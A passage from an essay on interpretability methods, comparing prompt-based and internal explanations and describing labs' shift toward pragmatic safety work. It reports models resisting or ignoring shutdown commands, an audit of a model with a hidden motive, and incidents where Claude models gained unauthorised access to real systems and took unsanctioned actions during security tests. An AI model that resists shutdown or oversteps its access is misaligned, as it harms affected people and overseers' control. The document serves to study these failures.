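These comparisons test only prediction, so they don't show that word counts explain an output. A method can predict an output accurately without following the computation that produced it. The comparisons also don't compare an internal account with input attribution. Jantsch and colleagues came closer to doing so by using internal information to score the words of a prompt. In their tests, attention weights and a method that traced the answer back through the layers both beat integrated gradients. But attention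 did slightly worse than random numbers in Huang and Chan's removal test, so internal information doesn't reliably improve the scores.

Internal methods have done better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In the audit of a model with a hidden motive, agents without access to the training data were several times as likely to succeed when they had a natural language autoencoder, though they still failed in most runs. Methods using only the text compared well with internal methods in the table above because someone had already named the property and labelled examples to train on, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no such examples.

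Simple experiments on the prompt can sometimes explain behaviour that seems to call for internal analysis. The DeepMind researchers recommend starting with the simplest tools, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complex ones only if those fail. They say that a real test of understanding is finding a minimal change to the prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively, and cite their work on models that resist shutdown as an example. They think designing a careful patching experiment takes much the same skill as choosing the best edit to a prompt, because both involve ruling out other explanations.

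This kind of prompt edit provides good causal support and prediction but does not identify the model's internal steps. That is enough for many purposes. A developer who learns that an ambiguous instruction made a model ignore a shutdown command can rewrite the instruction without knowing how the model processed it. The developer may still want to know whether other instructions could have the same effect, and identifying the internal state involved might make them easier to find.

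### What the laboratories now aim for

The DeepMind post announced a preference for simple methods and a change of aim, from completely reverse-engineering neural networks to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task on current models that resembles it, and judges methods by their results on that task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the change. Progress toward full understanding had been disappointing, and the errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. Self-repair made it hard to get clean results from interventions. Models had also come to rely more on sampled reasoning, long conversations and external tools, which makes the process behind an answer far more complicated than a single pass through the network.

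*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats ambitious work as one bet among several and does not claim that it is useless or should stop. One commenter objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. This is a fair point about research as a whole, but it has less force against a single team's choice of projects, especially since the post leaves room for curiosity-driven work if researchers later check the findings on an objective task.

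A partial account can still be useful. In a summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", as long as researchers combine interpretability with other techniques. That may well be enough for a monitor, which has many chances to detect a warning sign, but it is less reassuring for someone tracing a particular answer. If researchers have a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of detecting each concept, and an answer depends on five concepts, the chance of detecting all five is about 35%, assuming the detections are independent.

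Some researchers now think that the ambitious goal is closer than it looked in 2025. In his essay for Goodfire, Cammarata writes that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to thezvi, people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability compared the essay to historic breakthroughs, while many interpretability researchers called it fine. thezvi takes a position in between and doubts that the field is about to be solved. Readable neurons would make it easier to name the steps in a model's computation, but researchers would still have to work out which steps mattered for a given output and how much of the effect they accounted for.

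Anthropic has moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the previous year toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's goals include monitoring activations for problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning and investigating why models have misbehaved.

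Recent incidents show why an investigator might want both kinds of account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

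Lindsey cites both investigations as recent examples of his team's work. He says such cases often hinge on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors" drove its decisions. Input experiments are a good way to test contextual factors. An investigator can remove the sentence about the simulation, rerun the model many times in a safe environment and count how often it still attacks. But even if it attacks less often, that doesn't show whether the model still represented the systems as simulated when it broke in during the original run. It may have detected that they were real and continued. Activations from that moment could help distinguish these possibilities, if the researchers can show that the state they read affected what the model did next.

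Searching text remains the only practical way to find such cases. To check for further incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A feature attribution graph explains one token, so researchers can practically analyze the model's internals in detail at only a few moments in a few of those transcripts.
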